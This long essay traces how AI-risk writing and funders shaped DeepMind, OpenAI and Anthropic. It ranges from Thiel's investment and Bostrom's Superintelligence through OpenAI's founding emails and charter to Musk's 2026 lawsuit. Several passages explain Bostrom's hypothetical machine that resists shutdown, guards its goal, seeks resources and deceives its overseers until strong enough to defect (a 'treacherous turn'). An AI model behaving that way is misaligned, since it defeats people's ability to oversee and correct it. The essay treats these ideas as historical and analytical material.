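These accounts could all be true, since Yudkowsky might have made the introduction and Hassabis might then have talked about chess. But they give very different impressions of how much the introduction mattered. Hassabis says he had been preparing for the meeting for a year because he knew that Thiel loved chess. If he remembers correctly, he had picked out Thiel by the summer of 2009 and would have looked for another way to reach him if Yudkowsky hadn't been there. Yudkowsky and Soares have no obvious motive to exaggerate their role, because they now regard it with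 "ambivalence or regret".

Sources also disagree slightly about the size of the investment. Business Insider puts it at about $2.25 million. The financial newsletter Blockworks reports that Founders Fund paid $2.3 million in December 2010 for nearly half of DeepMind. Mallaby told Ferriss that it was $2 million at a valuation of $4 million, or half the company.

### What Thiel wanted

Mallaby gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund who had worked with Thiel at PayPal. Nosek had pushed the firm to invest in SpaceX, and in 2010 he was looking for another founder like Musk. The other partners disliked the idea of investing in a London company, and Nosek promised to fly there for the board meetings.

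Thiel was less enthusiastic, but the investment fit his theory of venture capital. He thought partners shouldn't vote on deals, because votes favour companies that nobody objects to, while nearly all the profit comes from a few unlikely successes. Suppose a firm puts $2 million into each of twenty companies, and each has a one in twenty chance of returning $100 million. The firm spends $40 million and gets back $100 million on average, even though nineteen of the companies typically fail. A committee that approved only companies it expected to succeed would reject all twenty. Shares in a company with an unpopular idea are also cheap, because few other investors are bidding for them.

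Thiel could therefore back DeepMind without being convinced that AGI was near, because Hassabis's belief suggested that he would persist. Thiel told Mallaby that a missionary entrepreneur tends to have one company inside him, and that Hassabis had to build AGI. Venture capitalists like such people because they don't give up.

The same theory helps explain why Thiel lost interest. According to the LessWrong review, by late 2012 he would not invest further because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understands "too expensive" but finds "too mainstream" bizarre, since hardly anyone was trying to build AGI in 2012. The second objection makes more sense if Thiel was thinking about the researchers DeepMind needed. That autumn Hinton's group won the image-recognition contest, and large companies began competing for people who could build neural networks, so investors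 could no longer get them cheaply.

His partners' objection was simply that DeepMind had no product. Hassabis thought this missed the point, because AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete. Nosek kept assuring him that Founders Fund, Thiel's firm, would lead the next round. Mallaby says the firm backed out of leading the third round at the last minute, though it still invested some money. Without a lead investor, Hassabis was soon spending half his time raising money in California.

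Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million. Mallaby estimates that Google spent nearly $10 billion on the lab's research over the next ten years, thousands of times what Founders Fund had invested at the start. The believers in the singularity who got DeepMind through its first few years couldn't have paid for research on that scale.

### Jaan Tallinn

Yudkowsky's writing led Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, to DeepMind. Tallinn found the writing online in 2009, went to meet Yudkowsky and began giving money to the Singularity Institute. He then invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic.

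Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, although people sometimes name him alongside Thiel as an original backer. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Tallinn evidently gave this account himself, in a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

Tallinn is probably the clearest case of Yudkowsky's writing changing what somebody did with his money. He read it and came to believe that AI could be catastrophic. Oddly, that belief led him to fund a company that was trying to build the technology he feared. He has said that he wanted some influence over how AI companies handled safety, which is a sensible aim, though a 1 per cent stake doesn't give an investor much influence.

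### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In February 2023 Sam Altman posted that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

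Yudkowsky is unlikely to have enjoyed the compliment, since he thinks AGI will kill everyone and Altman was telling him that he had brought it closer. Altman was also answering a critic of his company, so he may have been partly teasing. He was in a good position to know why he helped start OpenAI but had no first-hand knowledge of how DeepMind raised its money.

Yudkowsky and Soares quote Altman's claims in their book without endorsing them. They also say that, years before today's AI companies existed, people who wanted to build such machines knew MIRI as the group whose warnings they had to dismiss. Yudkowsky has become steadily more pessimistic. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In 2025 he told a reporter that there was a 99.5 per cent chance AI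 would kill him (DT Next, *DoomsdAI*).

The 2025 book makes mostly the same argument Yudkowsky reached twenty years earlier, now applied to neural networks. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals directly, so the goals it ends up with may match their intentions only in the situations they trained it on. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anybody builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. The intended readers have changed more. For years MIRI wrote largely for people clever enough to work on AI, but since 2023 it has concentrated on politicians and the general public, who aren't in a position to respond to its warnings by starting AI labs.

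In a 2025 lecture, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky, whose institute he once funded, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

Altman conflates the institute's conference with its warnings, but the introduction to Thiel didn't depend on the warnings. If the institute had kept its original aim of reaching the singularity quickly, it could still have held the same conference with the same donor in the room, and Hassabis could have made the same remark about chess. The Summit is good evidence that bringing believers and investors together helped DeepMind, but not that frightening people did.

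The warnings could also have encouraged people to build superintelligence. To argue that it might kill everyone, Yudkowsky had to convince readers that somebody could build it and that it would be the most powerful technology in history. An ambitious reader could accept all of this but believe that he personally could keep control of it. Legg doesn't fit this pattern very well, because he had been predicting AGI since reading Kurzweil in about 2000, and Yudkowsky was still in a hurry to build it then. Altman fits better, if he meant what he wrote.

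Some people defend MIRI's technical research separately from the conference. One commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on alignment research, says MIRI's attempt to solve alignment didn't make things significantly worse, and asks whether the world would really be better off if no competent team had tried. That seems right, but the conference did more for DeepMind than the research did.

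A stronger reply is that deep learning would have attracted the money anyway. Hinton's group in Toronto owed nothing to the Singularity Institute. Facebook opened an AI lab the next year. According to the LessWrong review, it also offered more than Google did for DeepMind, but Hassabis refused because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. So by 2014 a company whose chief executive had no special belief in AGI was willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for an AI lab.

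This reply is much stronger for 2013 than for 2010, when most investors thought Hassabis's plan was crazy. Without Nosek and Thiel, he would probably have had to wait two or three years for the boom, or do the work inside a university or a large company. The field would have lost less time than DeepMind, since the Toronto result didn't depend on DeepMind. But Zuckerberg's interest suggests that much of the new money would have gone into recognising photographs and choosing advertisements. It is less clear who else would have funded a lab whose stated purpose was AGI.

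## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and the founding of OpenAI

DeepMind's founders learned from blogs and mailing lists of the argument that superintelligence could be fatal. Five years later, Nick Bostrom made the argument in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014), which Sam Altman and Elon Musk both recommended publicly before they started OpenAI. Bostrom thought people should work out how to control a superintelligent machine before anyone built one, so his book is an odd inspiration for OpenAI, which set out to build one.

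### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2014) opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl, because it could help with their nests and keep watch for the neighbourhood cat. Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow, suggests learning how to tame owls first. The others think finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. Two or three stay behind to work on taming, which is very difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished, but he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

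Bostrom's argument starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion a decade earlier.

Bostrom then argues that machines with very different goals would share some reasons for action, an idea he calls *instrumental convergence*. He lists five things that would help with nearly any goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips can't make them after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death.

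How dangerous this is depends partly on how fast the machine improves. Bostrom uses a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the research, that effort grows with its intelligence. Whether the growth in intelligence then speeds up or slows down depends on how fast recalcitrance rises, and Thorstad disagrees with Good about how fast that is.

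A fast rise from human-level AI to superintelligence could put one project permanently ahead. If the leading project is six months ahead of the next and the rise takes ten years, its rivals will go through most of the rise alongside it. If the rise takes a week, the leader will finish before anyone else has started and may be able to stop them from ever finishing. Bostrom calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. The project, or the machine itself, could use it to become a *singleton*, his word for a single decision-making power with no rival at the global level.

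The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) identifies three theses behind Bostrom's claim that disaster may be the default outcome: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence. If all three hold, people would probably get only one chance to build such a machine safely, so Bostrom concludes that they have to solve the problem of controlling it before they build it.

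A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine that ruled everybody, so it isn't bad by definition. Bostrom was less certain than some of his readers. He wrote that many of the points in the book were "probably wrong", and thought it only somewhat likely that superintelligence would arrive this century.

### Why good behaviour might not reassure him

One objection is that AI systems get safer as they get smarter. Self-driving cars crash less often as their software improves, so people might reasonably trust a very intelligent system that has behaved well through years of testing.

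Bostrom himself sets out this objection at length in a passage republished as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He replies that a weak machine with bad goals has good reason to behave well, because people would otherwise shut it down. It might cooperate only until it was strong enough to win, a change he calls a *treacherous turn*. The machine need not have planned this from the beginning. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it may give helpful answers and earn money for years, until it is clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

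The reply weakens the evidence from testing, but it also makes Bostrom's view hard to test, since good behaviour fits both a safe machine and a dangerous one that is waiting until it is stronger. The reply is most convincing if machines improve quickly. If they improve gradually, some dangerous ones will probably act before they are strong enough to succeed, and people will have a warning. Researchers might also be able to look for signs of deception inside a system rather than rely on its behaviour.

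### Bostrom's later emphasis on speed

Twelve years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom made a case for building superintelligence fairly soon. He compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, they could expect to live about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everybody at once. Building it then raises life expectancy if:

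(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that figure would be 60, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 33 per cent.

Bostrom also considers when to launch AGI. Waiting makes sense if safety research is reducing the risk, but people die in the meantime. In many of his examples, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. The longest waits make sense when safety research is fairly slow but still useful, because a short wait is enough when research is very fast and waiting achieves little when it is very slow.

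The calculation counts only people who already exist. In 2014 Bostrom cared most about the vast number of people who might live in future, and from that point of view even a small risk of extinction can justify a long delay. This is probably more a change of emphasis than of view, because the 2014 book already had a section titled "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". In what appears to be his reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't necessarily endorse this perspective all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

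OpenAI's founders would have found the 2026 paper much more convenient than the book, but they had only the book.

### Musk, Hassabis and DeepMind

Musk was worried about AI before *Superintelligence* was published. In 2012 he showed Hassabis around his rocket factory and told him that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, writes in *The control key* (2023) that Hassabis told Musk to add AI to his list of dangers. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

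Hassabis gave the *New York Times* a slightly different version. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports him as saying that the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. In both versions, Musk learns of the danger from the head of an AI lab, two years before he could have read Bostrom's book.

A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and Google was soon trying to buy it. Musk urged Hassabis to refuse, saying "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*. Isaacson's biography adds that Musk and Luke Nosek, who had championed DeepMind at Founders Fund, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. They failed, and Google completed the purchase in early 2014.

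Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in early August 2014, within weeks of its publication, and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The next day he wrote that he hoped people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system when the computer starts.

In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Musk, Hassabis, Legg and Tallinn, among many others, for extensive discussions that helped him clarify his thinking. Some of the people he is supposed to have influenced therefore had a chance to shape the book. The book probably organised and strengthened a fear Musk already had.

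### Altman's two essays

Altman isn't in the book's acknowledgements, but there is better evidence that he learned from it. In early 2015 he ran Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and he published two blog essays about superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he wrote that it was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and called Bostrom's book "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

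Much of Bostrom's argument appears in Altman's essay. Altman wrote that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, because the resources people use would be useful for most goals. He compared this to washing your hands, which kills bacteria you have nothing against. He expected self-preservation to be a useful step towards many goals, and thought progress might look slow and then "go vertical". He also drew on his experience as a student in Stanford's AI lab, where he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

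The second essay was about what to do. Altman wanted governments to regulate the work, and proposed that they should:

- watch for groups making unusual progress, and have companies regularly show regulators what their systems can do
- require safeguards beyond a certain point, such as computers with no network connection and human approval for each round of self-improvement
- require the first superhuman machine to do no harm to humanity, to detect others under development, and otherwise to have no effect on the world
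- pay for research by groups that follow the rules, especially research on safety
- work out a longer-term plan for living with such machines, perhaps by merging with them

He took the rule against harming humanity from Asimov, so of the founders he came closest to wanting to make AI safe with a robot law. But he admitted that nobody knew how to build any of these rules into a machine.

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the essays and singled out Dario Amodei, who was then at Baidu. The others were Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute; Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism; Paul Buchheit and Geoff Ralston of Y Combinator; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; and Matt Bush. Altman was therefore already discussing the subject with people who knew this literature well, and some of what looks like Bostrom's influence may have come from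 them.

These essays are the best evidence that the book mattered to OpenAI. Altman wrote them before the company existed, named the book and repeated its reasoning. But he concluded from it that governments should regulate AI, and he didn't propose to build any.

### A lab to rival Google

Less than three months later, on 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world.

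*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email, along with other messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Musk thought the idea was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent him details of the mission, staff, pay and governance, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Altman still wanted to publish a letter calling for regulation, but now planned to wait until the lab was under way.

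The 2015 emails in the compilation are mostly about Google, hiring and control, and none mentions Bostrom. Altman's argument also doesn't explain why one more lab would make the world safer, even if somebody is bound to build superintelligence. A new lab would help if it were more careful than the others and built superintelligence first, but it could also make everyone hurry. Bostrom's book includes a simple model of such a race, in which any effort a team puts into safety slows it down. In the model, five teams take bigger risks than two because each has less chance of winning by being careful.

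Altman could have answered that Bostrom's fable of the sparrows has only one flock. If a second flock is already looking for an egg and has no interest in taming owls, staying home with Scronkfinkle to work out how to tame them may not help much. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on Google, the second flock, being careless. Google's AI lab was DeepMind, whose founders had worried about superintelligence for longer than Altman had.

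Musk says another reason OpenAI exists is an argument he had with Page at his own 44th birthday party, in California in July 2015. It went on late into the night beside a fire pit, while other guests gathered to listen. Page said that people would eventually merge with machines, and that different kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. The word comes from debates about the treatment of animals, where a speciesist is someone who gives human interests more weight just because they belong to humans.

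In Isaacson's account, Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Bostrom's argument would have given him a better reply. Page assumed that the most intelligent competitor would be the best, but under the orthogonality thesis the winner might care only about paper clips. Even someone with no preference for humans could regret losing everybody to such a winner.

"The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" Musk told a court in April 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The emails don't fit this account well, because if the quarrel took place in July 2015, Musk had agreed to Altman's plan weeks earlier. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which would fit the emails, but Metz and colleagues spoke to two people who were at the 2015 party. Musk and Page may have had the same argument more than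 once. Musk clearly distrusted Page on AI by the time Google was buying DeepMind, so the insult probably strengthened that distrust rather than causing it.

On 14 August 2015 Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, in a conference room at SpaceX. DeepMind's founders had insisted on the board when they sold the company to Google, and their later talks with Google about control went on for years. Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless. But Musk and Altman had by then been planning a competitor to DeepMind for nearly two months.

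That summer Musk and Altman also had dinner with several AI researchers at the Rosewood, a hotel in Silicon Valley, and they announced OpenAI on 11 December. Altman heard that day that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to the new staff, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, so as not to sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He had promised to cover whatever others didn't give, but gave about $38 million.

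By then Bostrom's ideas were easy to find. Three weeks earlier, *The New Yorker* had published Khatchadourian's long profile of him, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, says in *Import AI 445* (2026) that Bostrom introduced many people to superintelligence and AI risk. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *OpenAI Email Archives* says that Musk and Altman both met Bostrom in 2015, though this is only a recollection on a forum.

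### Why a non-profit?

Bostrom's book sets out a "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders promised much the same, and a non-profit is a natural way to keep such a promise because it has no owners to enrich. OpenAI's articles of incorporation state that it is "not organized for the private gain of any person".

The founders weren't firmly committed to the non-profit form, however. In November 2015 Altman suggested a non-profit, and Musk replied that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better. That same month Musk proposed an independent charity, according to Field's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

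The founders also had a practical reason to prefer a non-profit, which would have applied even if nobody had read Bostrom. OpenAI couldn't match Google's pay, so it had to offer researchers something else. Musk wrote that "the whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and in his draft he said that the pay was low but the goal and structure were right. In 2018 Greg Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". The founders may still have been sincere, since researchers are more likely to believe in a mission if the people recruiting them do.

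### Many holders of power

The founders worried mainly that one company, or one man, would control the first AGI. Musk suggested calling the lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", a reference to *The Lord of the Rings*. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a win for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad. He was using Tolkien's language to describe what Bostrom calls a singleton.

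Their solution was to give AI to as many people as possible. In March 2016, while preparing answers for a magazine, Brockman explained to Musk that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

Bostrom didn't recommend this, and he devotes a chapter to the many problems with a world of multiple superintelligent machines. Competition could push wages down to subsistence level or below, and one power might still take over later. Brockman's solution also works much better against misuse than against a failure of control. A thousand honest people with equally good AIs could probably stop one criminal with a powerful AI, but a thousand machines are no safer than one if nobody knows how to control them. Equality also lasts only if AI improves slowly, because if it improves quickly, whoever is slightly ahead could leave the others behind.

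In January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the court record sent Musk an article from the blog Slate Star Codex called "Should AI Be Open?" and warned him that open sourcing AI could increase the danger. Sutskever replied within an hour of receiving it. He accepted that if AI's abilities could rise quickly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous build unsafe AI. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, he wrote. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was good for recruitment for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup."

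Within a month of launching OpenAI, its leaders had privately dropped full openness as a long-term principle, for a reason Bostrom had given. In public they described a more open policy, although the founding statement originally said that AI should spread only as broadly as was safely possible.

### Altman's elected governors

A lab that plans to spread AI widely still has to settle who makes decisions in the meantime. In June 2015 Altman proposed five people for this role: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. The lab would use its technology "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. In October he suggested a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous.

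Five rich American men are still a small group, and Altman himself seems to have felt this. In Tad Friend's October 2016 profile in *The New Yorker*, he said that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he weren't involved he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. He was reading James Madison's notes on the 1787 Constitutional Convention for guidance.

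Madison is a sensible choice for someone worried about a singleton. The delegates had to create a government strong enough to act but unable to become a tyranny, so they divided power among bodies that could check each other. But state governments had sent those delegates, and the states then had to ratify the result, whereas nobody had asked Altman to write a constitution for AI, and OpenAI never held the election. Checks and balances also depend on no branch being able to suddenly overpower the rest, and Bostrom thought a superintelligence might make that possible.

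### The fight for control

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations would buy, and began planning a for-profit company. One proposal gave Musk 51.2 per cent of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11 per cent each. Musk told them he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman backed out in an email to Musk and Altman. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that Musk feared Hassabis might create one, so it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of money had made them slow to raise these concerns.

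Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. The exchange is better evidence that the founders feared concentrated power than anything in their public statements, because Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their largest donor. They also stood to gain, since they would have more say in a company Musk didn't control.

Musk kept comparing OpenAI with Google. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure", and he wanted to attach it to his car company, Tesla, whose revenue could pay for the research. The others refused, and he left the board in February. That December he told Altman that humanity's future was, unfortunately, "in the hands of Demis".

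### The 2018 charter

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This rule follows more directly than any of OpenAI's others from Bostrom's account of races, in which teams create danger by cutting corners to stay ahead. A team that has promised to help the leader has no reason to cut corners. The idea was in use inside the company before it appeared in a public document. Brockman wrote something close to it on 31 January, in his reply to Musk's warning of certain failure. He said that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race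 that stayed close until the end.

The promise has a large loophole because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values. The founders had started the company because they didn't trust Google, and companies rarely conclude that a competitor is more responsible than they are. OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause.

In its charter, OpenAI also said it expected safety concerns to reduce how much research it published, so Sutskever's private view of openness had become official. It promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". The next year, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit, capped investors' returns, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The non-profit's board kept formal control and used it to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

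### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the founding mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk said that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit "and I chose not to" (Quartz, 2026). He said he would have accepted a small for-profit arm "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". These statements are hard to reconcile with his negotiations in 2017 for most of the shares in a for-profit entity.

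Musk repeatedly described OpenAI as a charity. Reuters pointed out that the word doesn't appear in the 2015 launch announcement, although OpenAI's articles of incorporation state that it exists exclusively for charitable purposes. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" from a man who had lost a power struggle and now had his own for-profit AI lab. Altman denied trying to steal a charity. He testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

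On 18 May 2026 the jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, in a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner in *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

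## The atomic bomb as a model for building dangerous technology

In May 2015 Altman asked Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI", comparing his plan with the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Several AI founders use the same comparison. Physicists saw that the bombs were possible years before most politicians did, and some pushed to build them because they feared Hitler would get them first. Founders who fear superintelligence but want to build it anyway can cite those physicists as a respected precedent.

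### Rhodes's book at Anthropic

Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, published in 1986, won a Pulitzer Prize. The book, about 900 pages long, traces the physics from the discovery of the atomic nucleus to fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. It then covers the factories, the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico and the bombing of Hiroshima, with long accounts from survivors of what the bomb did. Rhodes also follows the physicist Niels Bohr, who tried in 1944 to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb early, hoping to prevent an arms race, but Churchill suggested confining him.

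In 2023, shortly before the film *Oppenheimer* came out, Rhodes discussed AI progress and the Manhattan Project on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that his book had become essential reading at Anthropic and was one of Amodei's favourites. The company's book club had ordered 100 copies, and Rhodes spoke to its members in San Francisco in late 2025. The physicists in his book were important actors at a turning point in history. The reporter, Cory Weinberg, thinks Anthropic owes much of its success to its employees' belief that they are too.

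Rhodes, who is 89, did not encourage this belief. He told Weinberg that "the moral panic side" of AI had struck him most, and that he sees such panic with every new technology. Preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal the "devil's excrement", and people protested against the first cars. He thinks society slowly develops legal, moral and cultural controls for each technology.

Coal and cars killed a great many people before those controls arrived, so Rhodes's reassurance depends on people surviving the early accidents. Bostrom argued that with superintelligence they might not. The reassurance is also odd coming from a historian of nuclear weapons, since few people would call the fear of those weapons a moral panic.

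### Szilard

Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he identified most with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany. In the interview, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he called J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, "a failure case". Amodei doesn't think larger-than-life personalities will get people through the arrival of AI, and wants "checks and balances everywhere".

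Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933. If an atom released two neutrons after absorbing one, those two could split two more atoms, and so on, until a lump of metal exploded. *William Lanouette's Interview*, a conversation with Szilard's biographer, also credits him with the idea of critical mass, the amount of material needed to keep the reaction going.

Szilard knew what the idea might lead to because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities. He later said that Wells was the reason he kept his patent secret, which he did by assigning it to the British navy in 1936. He was already taking the novel seriously in 1934, when he sent pages of it to a British industrialist with a letter suggesting that writers might forecast the uses of physics better than scientists. Few of the AI founders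 can show as clear a link between a novel and something they did.

After chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, Szilard asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. Within weeks of the group's first paper on neutrons from fission, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive. In 1940, Szilard did get Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans measured impure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water instead.

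Secrecy could also give the project away. The Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals and guessed that the work had become secret. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), a reader's blog post on Rhodes's book, quotes his April 1942 letter to Stalin. In it, Flerov complained that the main argument against uranium was that success "would be too good".

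In the summer of 1939 Szilard prepared the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter led to a committee and a first grant of $6,000. The American project became serious only in late 1941, after British physicists calculated that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry, so Szilard was only partly responsible for starting it.

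Szilard then lost control of the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the army, distrusted him so much that he tried to have him interned as an enemy alien. In 1945, with Germany beaten, Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japanese cities. He went to see James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed terms and refused them. Groves's office held the petition back, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

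Amodei's choice of Szilard is understandable but rather generous to himself. Szilard never ran a laboratory and had so little power that nobody had to listen to him in 1945. Amodei runs a company worth nearly a trillion dollars and negotiates with the Pentagon, so his job is much more like Oppenheimer's.

It is also unclear how much the book influenced him. The interviews date from five years after he helped start Anthropic, and it isn't clear from them when he first read Rhodes. The Information reports that he wrote early memos at OpenAI on computers with no internet connection, to guard against hackers. This resembles the secrecy Szilard urged, but someone could worry about spies without having read the book.

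### The case for being first

The argument that founders draw from this history goes roughly as follows:

1. Somebody can build the technology, so sooner or later somebody will.
2. That somebody may be careless or malicious.
3. Careful people should therefore build it before anyone else.

Altman made this argument in a 2015 email to Musk, with Google as the rival. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the arrival of very powerful AI a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", but he rejects the idea that disaster is inevitable.

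The atomic bomb was physically possible, but building one depended on a government's decision to pay for it. Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could produce enough uranium-235 without turning the whole United States into a factory. The Americans more or less did that, spending about $2 billion and employing more than 100,000 workers. German physicists knew the same physics and had started earlier, but in 1942 Germany's leaders concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and left them with a modest reactor project.

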